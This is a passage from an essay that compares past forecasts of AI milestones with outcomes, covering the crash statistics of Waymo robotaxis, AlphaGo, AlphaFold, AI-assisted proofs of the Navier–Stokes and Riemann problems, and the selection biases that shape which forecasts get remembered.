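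The largest set of injury figures comes from Waymo itself. On its safety page, the company reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to June 2026, in five urban areas. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same counties, and adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
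|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Any airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo puts the reduction at 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be as low as 85%, which would still be a large improvement.

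Levy and Murnane's example, a left turn against traffic, can end in what Waymo classes as an intersection crash between vehicles. Waymo had 15 such crashes with a reported injury, 96% fewer than the 404 expected at the human rate. The reduction for front-to-rear crashes was only 48%.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage using older data and a broader measure. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin, but the sample there was probably small because Waymo did not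 open to the public in Austin until 2025.

Tesla is far behind in driverless miles. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, puts its total at just over a million unsupervised miles by 3 September 2026, up from 380,000 in late July. In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish how many were supervised by a human.

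Several things still limit Waymo's service:

- **Area.** The cars stay within zones that Waymo has mapped in detail. In October it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.
- **Freeways.** Waymo stopped using them for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July, Hubbard reports. When it opened its Dallas service to everyone in August, it had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Its safety comparison leaves freeways out.
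- **Weather.** The cities in the comparison get no appreciable snow. Denver, which Waymo opened to riders in September, does.
- **Human help.** In California, Waymo's remote staff assisted a stopped car 161,824 times in the third quarter, about once every 200 miles.

The last item helps explain how a car can often meet situations it can't resolve and still have so few serious crashes, since it can stop and ask for help. A taxi in a city can usually stop safely, but a car in the fast lane of a freeway may not be able to.

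### From a good demonstration to dependable driving

Suppose a self-driving system makes dangerous mistakes at random, on average once every thousand miles. It has a 98% chance of completing a 20-mile demonstration without one, but an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would face an average of one a month.

By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in its cities have a serious crash about once every 4.8 million miles. If every mistake caused a serious crash, a system that made one mistake every 1,000 miles would have to become 4,800 times more reliable to match them. Most mistakes do not cause serious crashes, but if one in a hundred did, the system would still have to become 48 times more reliable.

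The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much Google's cars still had to improve in 2012. One safety intervention per 50,000 miles is about 95 times as frequent as one serious human crash per 4.8 million miles. The actual gap was smaller, because some interventions would have prevented only a scrape or nothing at all. But Brin's figure came from cars that had human help in certain situations, so it may have made the system look better than it was.

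Improvement gets harder because common problems are the first to show up. Here is an invented example. Suppose a system cannot handle three groups of situations:

| Kinds of situation | How often each kind occurs | Failures from the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | once in 10,000 miles | one per 1,000 miles |
| 100 | once in 1 million miles | one per 10,000 miles |
| 1,000 | once in 100 million miles | one per 100,000 miles |

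Fixing the first group of problems makes the system about ten times more reliable. The next tenfold improvement requires ten times as many fixes, and the cars must drive a hundred times further to encounter each problem once. In 300,000 miles, the distance Google had reached in 2012, a fleet would miss about three-quarters of the problems in the second group. In Waymo's 271 million miles, each problem in the third group would occur fewer than three times on average.

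Nobody knows the true distribution of situations, but engineers do not have to encounter and solve each one separately, because a model that has learned to avoid one kind of obstacle may avoid others. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes replacing many specialised programs with a few large models, which learn from data what is relevant. The company also drives tens of billions of miles in simulation. It simulates how other cars react, because cars in a replayed recording do not respond when the simulated car swerves.

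Even so, Waymo thinks there is no substitute for driving without a person in the car, since a human supervisor may smooth over a problem without anyone noticing. It calls the gradual improvement of a driver-assistance system into a driverless one "a false summit". Tesla takes roughly that approach, so Waymo has an interest in criticizing it. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice-president Srikanth Thirumalai gives another reason why better AI alone is not enough, which is that even the best models still make things up, and a car can't undo a mistake and try again. Waymo therefore has a separate system check each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

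A developer must also show that the rare failures have become rare enough. If failures happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/r, so a developer needs about 3/r miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below r.

| Event | Human drivers: one per | Miles needed with no such event | Time at 4 million miles a week |
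|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 265,000 miles | 800,000 | 1–2 days |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 4.8 million miles | 14 million | 3–4 weeks |
| Death | about 83 million miles | 250 million | over a year |

The first two rows use Waymo's benchmarks, and the third uses a national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. The weekly distance is about what Waymo was driving earlier in 2026.

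By this test, the early successes proved very little. A car that finished the 132-mile desert course had shown only that it probably failed less than once every 44 miles. Google's 300,000 miles without an accident were also weak evidence. At the human accident rate in the insurance institute's study, a car no safer than an ordinary driver would have about a 30% chance of the same record, and Google's cars had people aboard to prevent accidents. Tesla's first million unsupervised miles are also too few to judge by, because a system with the human rate of serious crashes would have an 81% chance of completing them without one.

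The required distance grows if some failures occur or if the improvement is modest. Showing that a system causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would take roughly 4.5 billion miles of driving, or more than twenty years at 4 million miles a week. Waymo could establish its lead on serious crashes sooner because the difference is so large, but it says it still has too few miles to judge deaths separately.

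### The error under three definitions

The first definition of success is a demonstration ride on public roads with nobody able to take over. Google did this in October 2015, with a blind passenger alone in the car. The second is a paid driverless service open to the public in at least one city. Waymo opened one in October 2020. The third is driving anywhere, or, as Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) put it, having vehicles "able to operate across wide geographical areas with no drivers necessary". Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving work, has a similar test, which is that people no longer have to get a driving licence.

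The table gives each forecast's error ratio under the three definitions. Levy and Murnane set no date, so their row uses an assumed thirty years. The car executives' "decade or more" counts as ten years.

| Forecast | Estimate (years) | Demonstration | Paid service | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | 30 (assumed) | 0.4 | 0.5 | at least 0.7 |
| Brin, 2012 | 5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | at least 2.8 |
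| Urmson, 2015 | 4 | under 0.1 | 1.3 | at least 2.8 |
| Car executives, 2015 | 10 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | at least 1.1 |

A demonstration came sooner than Brin expected, but a service came later. The car executives expected a paid service to take twice as long as it did, but they have already proved too optimistic about cars that can drive anywhere. Nobody can yet say which way Levy and Murnane erred on the third definition, because the thirty years they assumed do not end until 2034.

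The answer also depends on whether a forecast is judged by the whole industry's progress or only by that of the company that made it. Ford's date of 2021 was about right for the industry, since Waymo had a small driverless service by then, but completely wrong for Ford's own cars. Musk's promise of a million robotaxis was wrong by either standard.

The wording of some forecasts indicates which definition to use. Levy and Murnane wrote about a turn in traffic, which Waymo's cars now make routinely, so they overestimated the difficulty of that task. Urmson was answering a question about cars for sale, and hoped his son would never need a licence. That is close to the third definition, under which his error ratio is at least 2.8. Brin's phrase "public streets" could mean a demonstration or a service.

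Musk now expects the hardest version, unsupervised driving that works everywhere on Earth, in 2027. In December 2026 he was "99% confident" that Tesla would achieve it the following year, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*. If Tesla does so by the end of 2027, the ratios for Brin and Urmson will both end up at about 3.

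## Which AI goals were reached earlier than expected?

Whether forecasts for self-driving cars were too optimistic or too pessimistic depends on what counts as success. The definition matters much less for beating the best human players at Go and predicting the shapes of proteins. Each goal had an agreed test, and AI systems passed it years or decades ahead of most recorded forecasts, though a few forecasters got the date of the Go victory nearly right.

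### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and keen Go player, told the *New York Times* that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," and perhaps longer. He thought a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of practice.

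Chess programs look ahead through possible moves and replies, then score the positions they reach, largely by adding up the value of the pieces. Neither half of this method worked in Go. A typical position has about 35 legal moves in chess and about 250 in Go, so looking six moves ahead means examining 1.8 billion sequences in chess and 240 trillion in Go. At Deep Blue's speed of about 200 million positions a second, the chess search takes nine seconds and the Go search takes two weeks. Programs can skip many of these sequences, but the search in Go remains far larger.

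Scoring positions was probably a bigger problem for Go programs than the number of possible moves. All stones are alike, and a group's value depends on whether it will survive, which may not become clear for another fifty moves. Programs played badly even on nine-by-nine boards, where there are not many more moves to choose from than in chess.

In 2006 Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist, found a way around the scoring problem. His program Crazy Stone played the game to the end many times from a given position, using largely random moves, and counted how often each side won. It then ran more of these playouts on the moves that had done best so far. Researchers call this Monte Carlo tree search.

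Weaker Go players start with extra stones on the board, so the handicap a program needs to beat professionals is a rough measure of progress. In 2008 the program MoGo beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap, and in March 2012 Zen beat a leading professional with four stones. If progress had continued at that rate, programs would have needed no handicap by about 2015. But in March 2014 Crazy Stone still had four stones when it beat the professional Norimoto Yoda.

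Soon afterwards *Wired* magazine asked Coulom when a program would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. In his book *Superintelligence*, published that summer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also guessed about a decade if programs kept gaining roughly one rank a year.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, made a much closer estimate. In October 2007 he wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that a Go machine of world-champion strength was possible within ten years. He was more accurate about the date than about the method, which he expected to be brute-force search, as in Deep Blue.

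DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, built the program AlphaGo by combining Coulom's kind of search with neural networks. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), by David Silver and colleagues, describes the method. The team trained one network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the next move 57% of the time. They then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it to favour moves that led to wins.

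Silver and colleagues trained a second network to estimate who was winning, using another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. They had first tried using whole games, but successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share the same result, so the network memorised outcomes instead of learning to evaluate positions.

The search used the first network to decide which moves deserved attention. At each step it followed the move with the highest value of

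Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N).

Q is the average result the search has found for that move so far, and P is the probability the first network gave it. N is the number of times the search has tried the move, T is the total number of tries for all moves from the same position, and c is a constant.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried move A 99 times and move B once. A has an average result of 0.50 and a probability of 0.40, and B has 0.45 and 0.10. The formula gives 0.54 for A and 0.95 for B, so the search tries B next. If B's average stays at 0.45, the search returns to A once B has been tried eleven times, because B's value is then lower than A's. The search therefore still tries moves to which the first network gave a low probability, but only a few times unless their results are good.

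When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it by averaging the second network's evaluation with the result of one quick playout. When the search ended, it played the move it had tried most often. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

In October 2015, the Go program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. Silver and colleagues called this "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". But Fan was well below the world's best, and Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. AlphaGo won their March 2016 match 4–1.

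| Forecast | Estimate (years) | Time to the Lee match (years) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, July 1997 | 100 or more | 18.6 | under 0.2 |
| Hsu, October 2007 | at most 10 | 8.4 | at least 0.8 |
| Coulom, May 2014 | about 10 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Bostrom, July 2014 | about 10 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

Coulom may have been wrong mostly about how much effort people would soon put into Go, and less about how hard it was. Until then, individuals and small university groups had written most of the strong programs. The DeepMind paper has twenty authors, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. An early sign of AlphaGo's success came in December 2014, when two teams, one of them including DeepMind researchers, reported that neural networks could choose good Go moves without any search.

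Go programs remained unreliable against some opponents after AlphaGo's victory. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a successor to AlphaGo that plays far better than any person. Ordinary amateurs could beat this program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. One of the team then learned its trick, which involves surrounding a ring-shaped group of stones, and used it to beat top programs himself.

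### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape that largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can measure the shape, usually by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein, but one structure can take months or years. In the early 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that a protein could refold by itself after chemicals had unravelled it. The sequence of amino acids therefore had to contain the information needed to work out the shape.

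As in Go, there were too many possibilities to try them all. Even if each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes (3^100).

Since 1994 the biologist John Moult and his colleagues have run a blind test called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) every two years. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just worked out or will soon work out, but have not published. Research groups send in predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures.

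The main score is the average of four percentages, which are the shares of amino acids that lie within one, two, four and eight ångströms of their true positions when the predicted structure is laid over the measured one. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, slightly less than the width of a carbon atom.) If 30% of the amino acids are within one ångström, 60% within two, 85% within four and 95% within eight, the prediction scores 67.5. Moult treated a prediction that scored about 90 as roughly equal to a laboratory measurement.

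The structure of a protein is easier to predict when it resembles a known one, because a program can start from the known shape. Proteins in the hardest category have no such template, and scores in this category had improved little for about a decade before the mid-2010s. The best models there averaged 52.9 in 2016.

Some of the progress after that came from comparing related proteins across species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold, which used a neural network to estimate the distance between each pair of amino acids from these patterns. It then adjusted the chain's shape to fit those distances. AlphaFold produced good structures for 24 of the 43 targets in the hardest category, and the next best group did so for 14. The average score for the best models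 in that category rose to 65.7.

DeepMind rebuilt the system for 2020. The new network passed information back and forth between the comparison of related sequences and its working estimate of the amino acids' arrangement. It then predicted the atoms' positions directly and fed the prediction back in to refine it. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured and made public over several decades.

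The new AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 in the hardest category. It typically misplaced the protein's backbone by 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. To rule out a trick, Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, asked for a prediction of a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to solve for a decade. With the prediction, his team made sense of its old X-ray data in half an hour.

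Most of the evidence about what biologists had expected comes from what they said afterward. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate who worked on protein structures, said the advance came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". Janet Thornton, another leading structural biologist, had begun to think she would not live to see it. Neither scientist had published a predicted date beforehand, and people who have just been surprised may exaggerate how sure they had been.

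A forecaster could have done better by extrapolating from past scores. At the record rate of improvement set between 2016 and 2018, the score in the hardest category would have reached 87 in early 2022, just over three years after the 2018 results. It took two years, an error ratio of about 0.6. The comparison is rough, because the earlier scores are averages of the best models from any group and the 2020 score is AlphaFold's median. Still, anyone who took the 2018 results seriously would have avoided most of the surprise that Ramakrishnan described.

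In December 1999 IBM announced that it would spend $100 million over five years on Blue Gene, a supercomputer whose first task would be to simulate how proteins fold. IBM built the computers, but simulating the physics did not give biologists a general way to predict protein structures. IBM had not promised to solve that problem, so its plan has no error ratio, but the plan suggests that some well-informed people in 1999 hoped for faster progress than they got.

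CASP tests predictions of the final shape of single proteins, and AlphaFold left several related problems open. It does not explain how a chain folds, and it usually gives one fixed shape for proteins that must move to work. In *AlphaFold2 fails to predict protein fold switching* (2022), Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold2 on 98 proteins that each have two distinct structures. In 94% of cases, its predictions matched one structure and missed the other. When DeepMind applied AlphaFold to nearly all human proteins in 2021, it made high-confidence predictions for only 58% of the amino acids, partly because many parts of human proteins have no fixed shape. DeepMind and others have since made progress on predicting the shapes of proteins bound together and on generating several possible shapes for one protein.

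### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions, the function is zero only when the real part of the input is exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros control how regularly the prime numbers occur. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis implies the primes up to n are about as evenly spread as if each number x had been prime at random with probability 1/ln(x). The number of primes up to n would then differ from the number expected under that random model by little more than √n.

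Mathematicians have long found it hard to judge which problems are hardest. In a well-known story, David Hilbert told an audience around 1920 that he expected to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in his lifetime. He thought the youngest people present might live to see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, but that nobody in the room would see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental (not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). The proofs came in the reverse order, with the transcendence proof about ten years later, Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Hilbert was in his late fifties when he made the predictions, so if he expected to live another 25 or 30 years, his error ratio for Riemann was about 4.

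By 2025 forecasters had shifted in the opposite direction. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had several questions about the Millennium Prize problems, seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Six were still unsolved. A late-2025 snapshot of isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) includes forecasts for some related questions. The 21 people who forecast dates for each of the six problems gave a median of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. A group of 61 expected someone to solve one of the six by September 2031, and 230 people put the chance that AI would solve the next one at 38%.

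Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), asked 339 experts the less demanding question of how likely AI was to solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. The median answer was 60%. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and a quarter gave less than 30%. The panel also gave probabilities for 2027 and 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. If the chance is the same each year, 60% over fifteen years is about 6% a year.

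AI solved the first of the problems within a year of LEAP's report. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can, by developing a singularity in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a group of 10,000 AI agents found the proof, and a program checked it in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

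OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem after about 88 hours, according to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. OpenAI had set them to work on all the open Millennium problems after hearing a rumour that two had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on Navier–Stokes with commercial AI models for almost a year, and a dispute over credit followed. OpenAI announced no solution to the other problems it had tried, which included the Riemann hypothesis.

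A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of 1/2, still looked distant in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had asked an unreleased version of Claude, its AI model, to attempt one. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Claude soon gave up and turned to the related question of what share of these zeros can be proved to have that real part. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% do. After 650 ideas that did not work, Claude raised this to 67.2%. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was impressed but saw "no pathway" from any of these methods to a proof of the hypothesis.

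The work that led to the proof began with a weaker version of the hypothesis, which says that the zeros lie no more than 3/8 from the line where Riemann conjectured they were. OpenAI released a proof of this version on 6 October, among hundreds of new results. Aaronson notes that the weaker version already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory. Its proof was one of the few recent AI proofs that human experts had worked through, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

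Alpöge announced the full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of finding it with Claude. Alpöge's timeline covers 41 days, starting with one of OpenAI's results of 6 October.

The proof developed from an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised in the late 1960s for an easier version of the problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. To limit the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a function with a zero repeated many times at each solution. A function's degree limits how many zeros it can have, counting repeats, so it also limits the number of solutions. Mathematicians couldn't apply this method to the original problem because detecting a repeated zero requires taking derivatives, and nobody knew how to differentiate a whole number.

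Alpöge found a simplified setting in which two ideas together did the same job, and steered Claude towards the corresponding setting for the primes. Ideas from the simplified setting led them to try a chain of theta lifts, operations that each turn one highly symmetric function into another and imitate one repetition of a zero. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge wrote that this was one of tens of examples that left him in awe, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

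Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Checking a proof by computer is only useful if the theorem is stated correctly. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed this within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof. Rubinstein ran another full check at the University of Waterloo and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

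The forecasts had moved earlier over the year but were still much too late. Mowshowitz reports that Metaculus's central estimate for when someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July. It had moved to 2035 a few days before the announcement, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). About a month before that, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050.

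| Forecast made | Forecaster | Predicted date | Estimate (years) | Outcome (years) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Metaculus, 21 people | December 2059 | 34 | 1 | 0.03 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, separate question | 2040s | 14–23 | 0.4 | about 0.02 |
| October 2026 | Tao | 2050 | about 24 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| November 2026 | Metaculus, as in July | 2035 | about 9 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

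The ratios get worse down the table, even though the first forecast missed by 33 years and the last by about nine. Any forecast of several years made a week before success will have a tiny ratio. A fair comparison would use forecasts made a similar length of time before the outcome, or measure the error in years.

These Metaculus figures are also weak evidence of what informed people believed. Mowshowitz points out that many users do not keep their forecasts up to date, and thinks the true expectation in November was somewhat earlier than 2035, though much later than 2026. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI working alone will solve a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. Only 20 people had answered by late 2025, and their median was June 2035. The estimate for the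 next Millennium problem is a little more informative because it comes from 61 people. They expected to wait almost six years and it took about ten months, a ratio of 0.14.

Better-informed forecasters were surprised too. After the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate forecasting record, whether anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. They gave it a 10% chance, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so this result alone does not prove them wrong, but it fits the other errors, which are all in the same direction.

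The hypothesis may have been easier to prove than people thought. Häggström considers this wishful thinking and cites a reply by Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, who accepted the suggestion but added that better AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected. The suggestion deserves more credit than Häggström gives it. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, has a draft of more than 900 pages that attempts a different proof. He says it still has many problems, but if he can fix them, people would have been close to a proof without AI. The early result doesn't show which explanation is right, because faster progress in AI and an easier problem would both have brought the date forward.

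### How many attempts failed

OpenAI's release of 6 October gives some idea of how often AI systems fail at open problems. The company said it had given its model about 4,000 problems, and the release contained 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

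| Result | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | about 234 | 6% |
| Special cases solved | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | about 38 | 1% |
| Nothing released | about 3,630 | 91% |

By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, repaired 14, and supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on a ChatGPT Pro subscription, so a longer search might have solved more.

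Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or failure rate. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. The total of 4,000 gives a crude failure rate, but that rate depends on which problems the company chose. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported solving 45% in an earlier announcement.

Even with a failure rate of 91%, the successes can be very surprising. Ninety of the solved problems were on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. But someone who hears only about the solved problems will overestimate how many others will soon be solved. This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it long in advance as a sign of very advanced AI. At least two well-funded AI attempts to solve it had also failed earlier in the year.

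### What the proofs left undone

Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein and several AI models have been writing an explanation in ordinary mathematical language. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove, although the Lean version covers the whole argument. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof greatly, while Aaronson thinks explaining and reconstructing its ideas will probably take years. In an earlier post, *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical uses for any of the October results, but he expected some to follow once people understood them.

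Four Millennium problems remain, including P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Within about a week of Alpöge's announcement, the chance implied by a prediction market's price that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the new one is an overreaction.

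## Are the famous cases a fair sample?

The best-known forecasts lean slightly towards optimism, but a different choice of cases would reverse the result. The table below takes one forecast for each of nine goals. Two famous cases are missing because they have no usable estimate. The Dartmouth proposal set no date for machines that use language, and the biologists surprised by AlphaFold had not published a forecast for protein structure prediction.

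| Goal, as scored here | Forecast | Estimated time | Actual time | Error ratio | Logarithm (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program recognises simple objects in a picture | Papert, 1966 | 3.5 weeks | 43 months | about 50 | 5.6 |
| Computers translate most passages understandably | Dostert, 1954 | 5 years | nearly 60 years | 12 | 3.6 |
| A computer beats the world chess champion | Simon, 1957 | 10 years | 39.5 years | 4 | 2.0 |
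| People can buy a car that needs no licensed driver | Urmson, 2015 | 4 years | not reached after 11 years | at least 2.8 | at least 1.5 |
| AI is "substantially solved", if the systems of 2026 count | Minsky, 1967 | 25–30 years | 59 years | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| A driverless taxi service opens to the public in one city | Brin, 2012 | 5 years | 8 years | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| A program beats a top Go player without a handicap | Coulom, 2014 | 10 years | 1.8 years | 0.18 | −2.5 |
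| Someone solves another Millennium problem | Metaculus, 2025 | almost 6 years | 10 months | 0.14 | −2.8 |
| Someone proves the Riemann hypothesis | Metaculus, 2025 | 34 years | 1 year | 0.03 | −5.1 |

The median logarithm is 1.1, so the typical goal took about twice as long as estimated. It still took longer than estimated if we leave out either the two most famous failures or the two most famous successes. The median falls to 0.7, a ratio of 1.6, without machine translation and the MIT vision project, which are probably the most famous failures. Leaving out the successes, Go and the Riemann hypothesis, raises it to at least 1.5, a ratio of 2.8 or more.

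This result is easy to reverse, though. Without the two failures, the median is Brin's forecast. If he meant only a demonstration ride, his ratio is 0.6 and the median turns negative. Counting more forecasts per goal has the same effect. Adding those by Hut, Hsu and Bostrom about Go, and by Levy and Murnane and the car executives about driving, gives a median of about −0.6, equivalent to goals taking two-thirds of the estimated time. For the Riemann hypothesis, replacing Metaculus's forecast with Hilbert's from about 1920 changes the ratio from 0.03 to about 4.

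These nine goals are not a random sample. Even a random sample of nine would prove little, because a fair coin lands heads in at least six of nine tosses about a quarter of the time.

### How a forecast becomes famous

People are more likely to publish a belief they think others don't share, and a near date makes a better book than a distant one. AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, gives an example in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to seem human in conversation. A collection of AI predictions included Kurzweil's side of the bet but not Kapor's.

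Retelling adds to the effect. Suppose that half of a hundred forecasts turn out too optimistic and half too pessimistic, and that writers retell twenty of the optimistic ones and five of the pessimistic ones. Their readers will think that 80% of forecasts were too optimistic. The way some lists are compiled almost guarantees this result. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* includes only missed deadlines, and 22 of its 23 entries "aimed too soon". Keenable does call it a curated sample. A web page called *overly optimistic ai claims* concludes that "timelines are almost always too short", which does not follow from examples picked for their optimism.

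Cautious researchers, by contrast, often leave no record of their views. Muehlhauser found that most AI researchers had become wary of bold forecasts by the mid-1970s. The collection of predictions he examined contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. He suggests that the sceptics of the 1950s and 1960s may have had less reason to write their views down.

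Researchers who need money may also promise more than they believe. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* that when funding was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Suppose a researcher promises to reach a goal in twenty years but privately expects it to take thirty. If it takes sixty, the promise has a ratio of 3, while the private estimate has a ratio of 2. Funding can also make people sound more cautious than they are. Powell (2023) studied a 1972 conference at Lake Como where AI researchers said it was too early to speculate about the social effects of their work. She argues that this was disingenuous and partly a response to threats to their funding.

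Comparing public statements with surveys of similar people shows roughly how far the statements differ from ordinary opinion. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* makes this comparison for seven surveys. In three, the median date for human-level AI was 7 to 23 years later than in public statements by comparable people, and in one it was two years earlier. The other three surveys mixed different kinds of people, and their medians fell between the dates for those groups. AI Impacts estimates that the typical gap is about a decade, but the groups were small and only loosely matched.

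Successes that came earlier than expected are also a selected sample, because people remember them for the surprise. Hsu's 2007 forecast that a Go machine could reach world-champion strength within ten years gets little attention because it was correct. The roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model produced nothing that the company released also get little attention.

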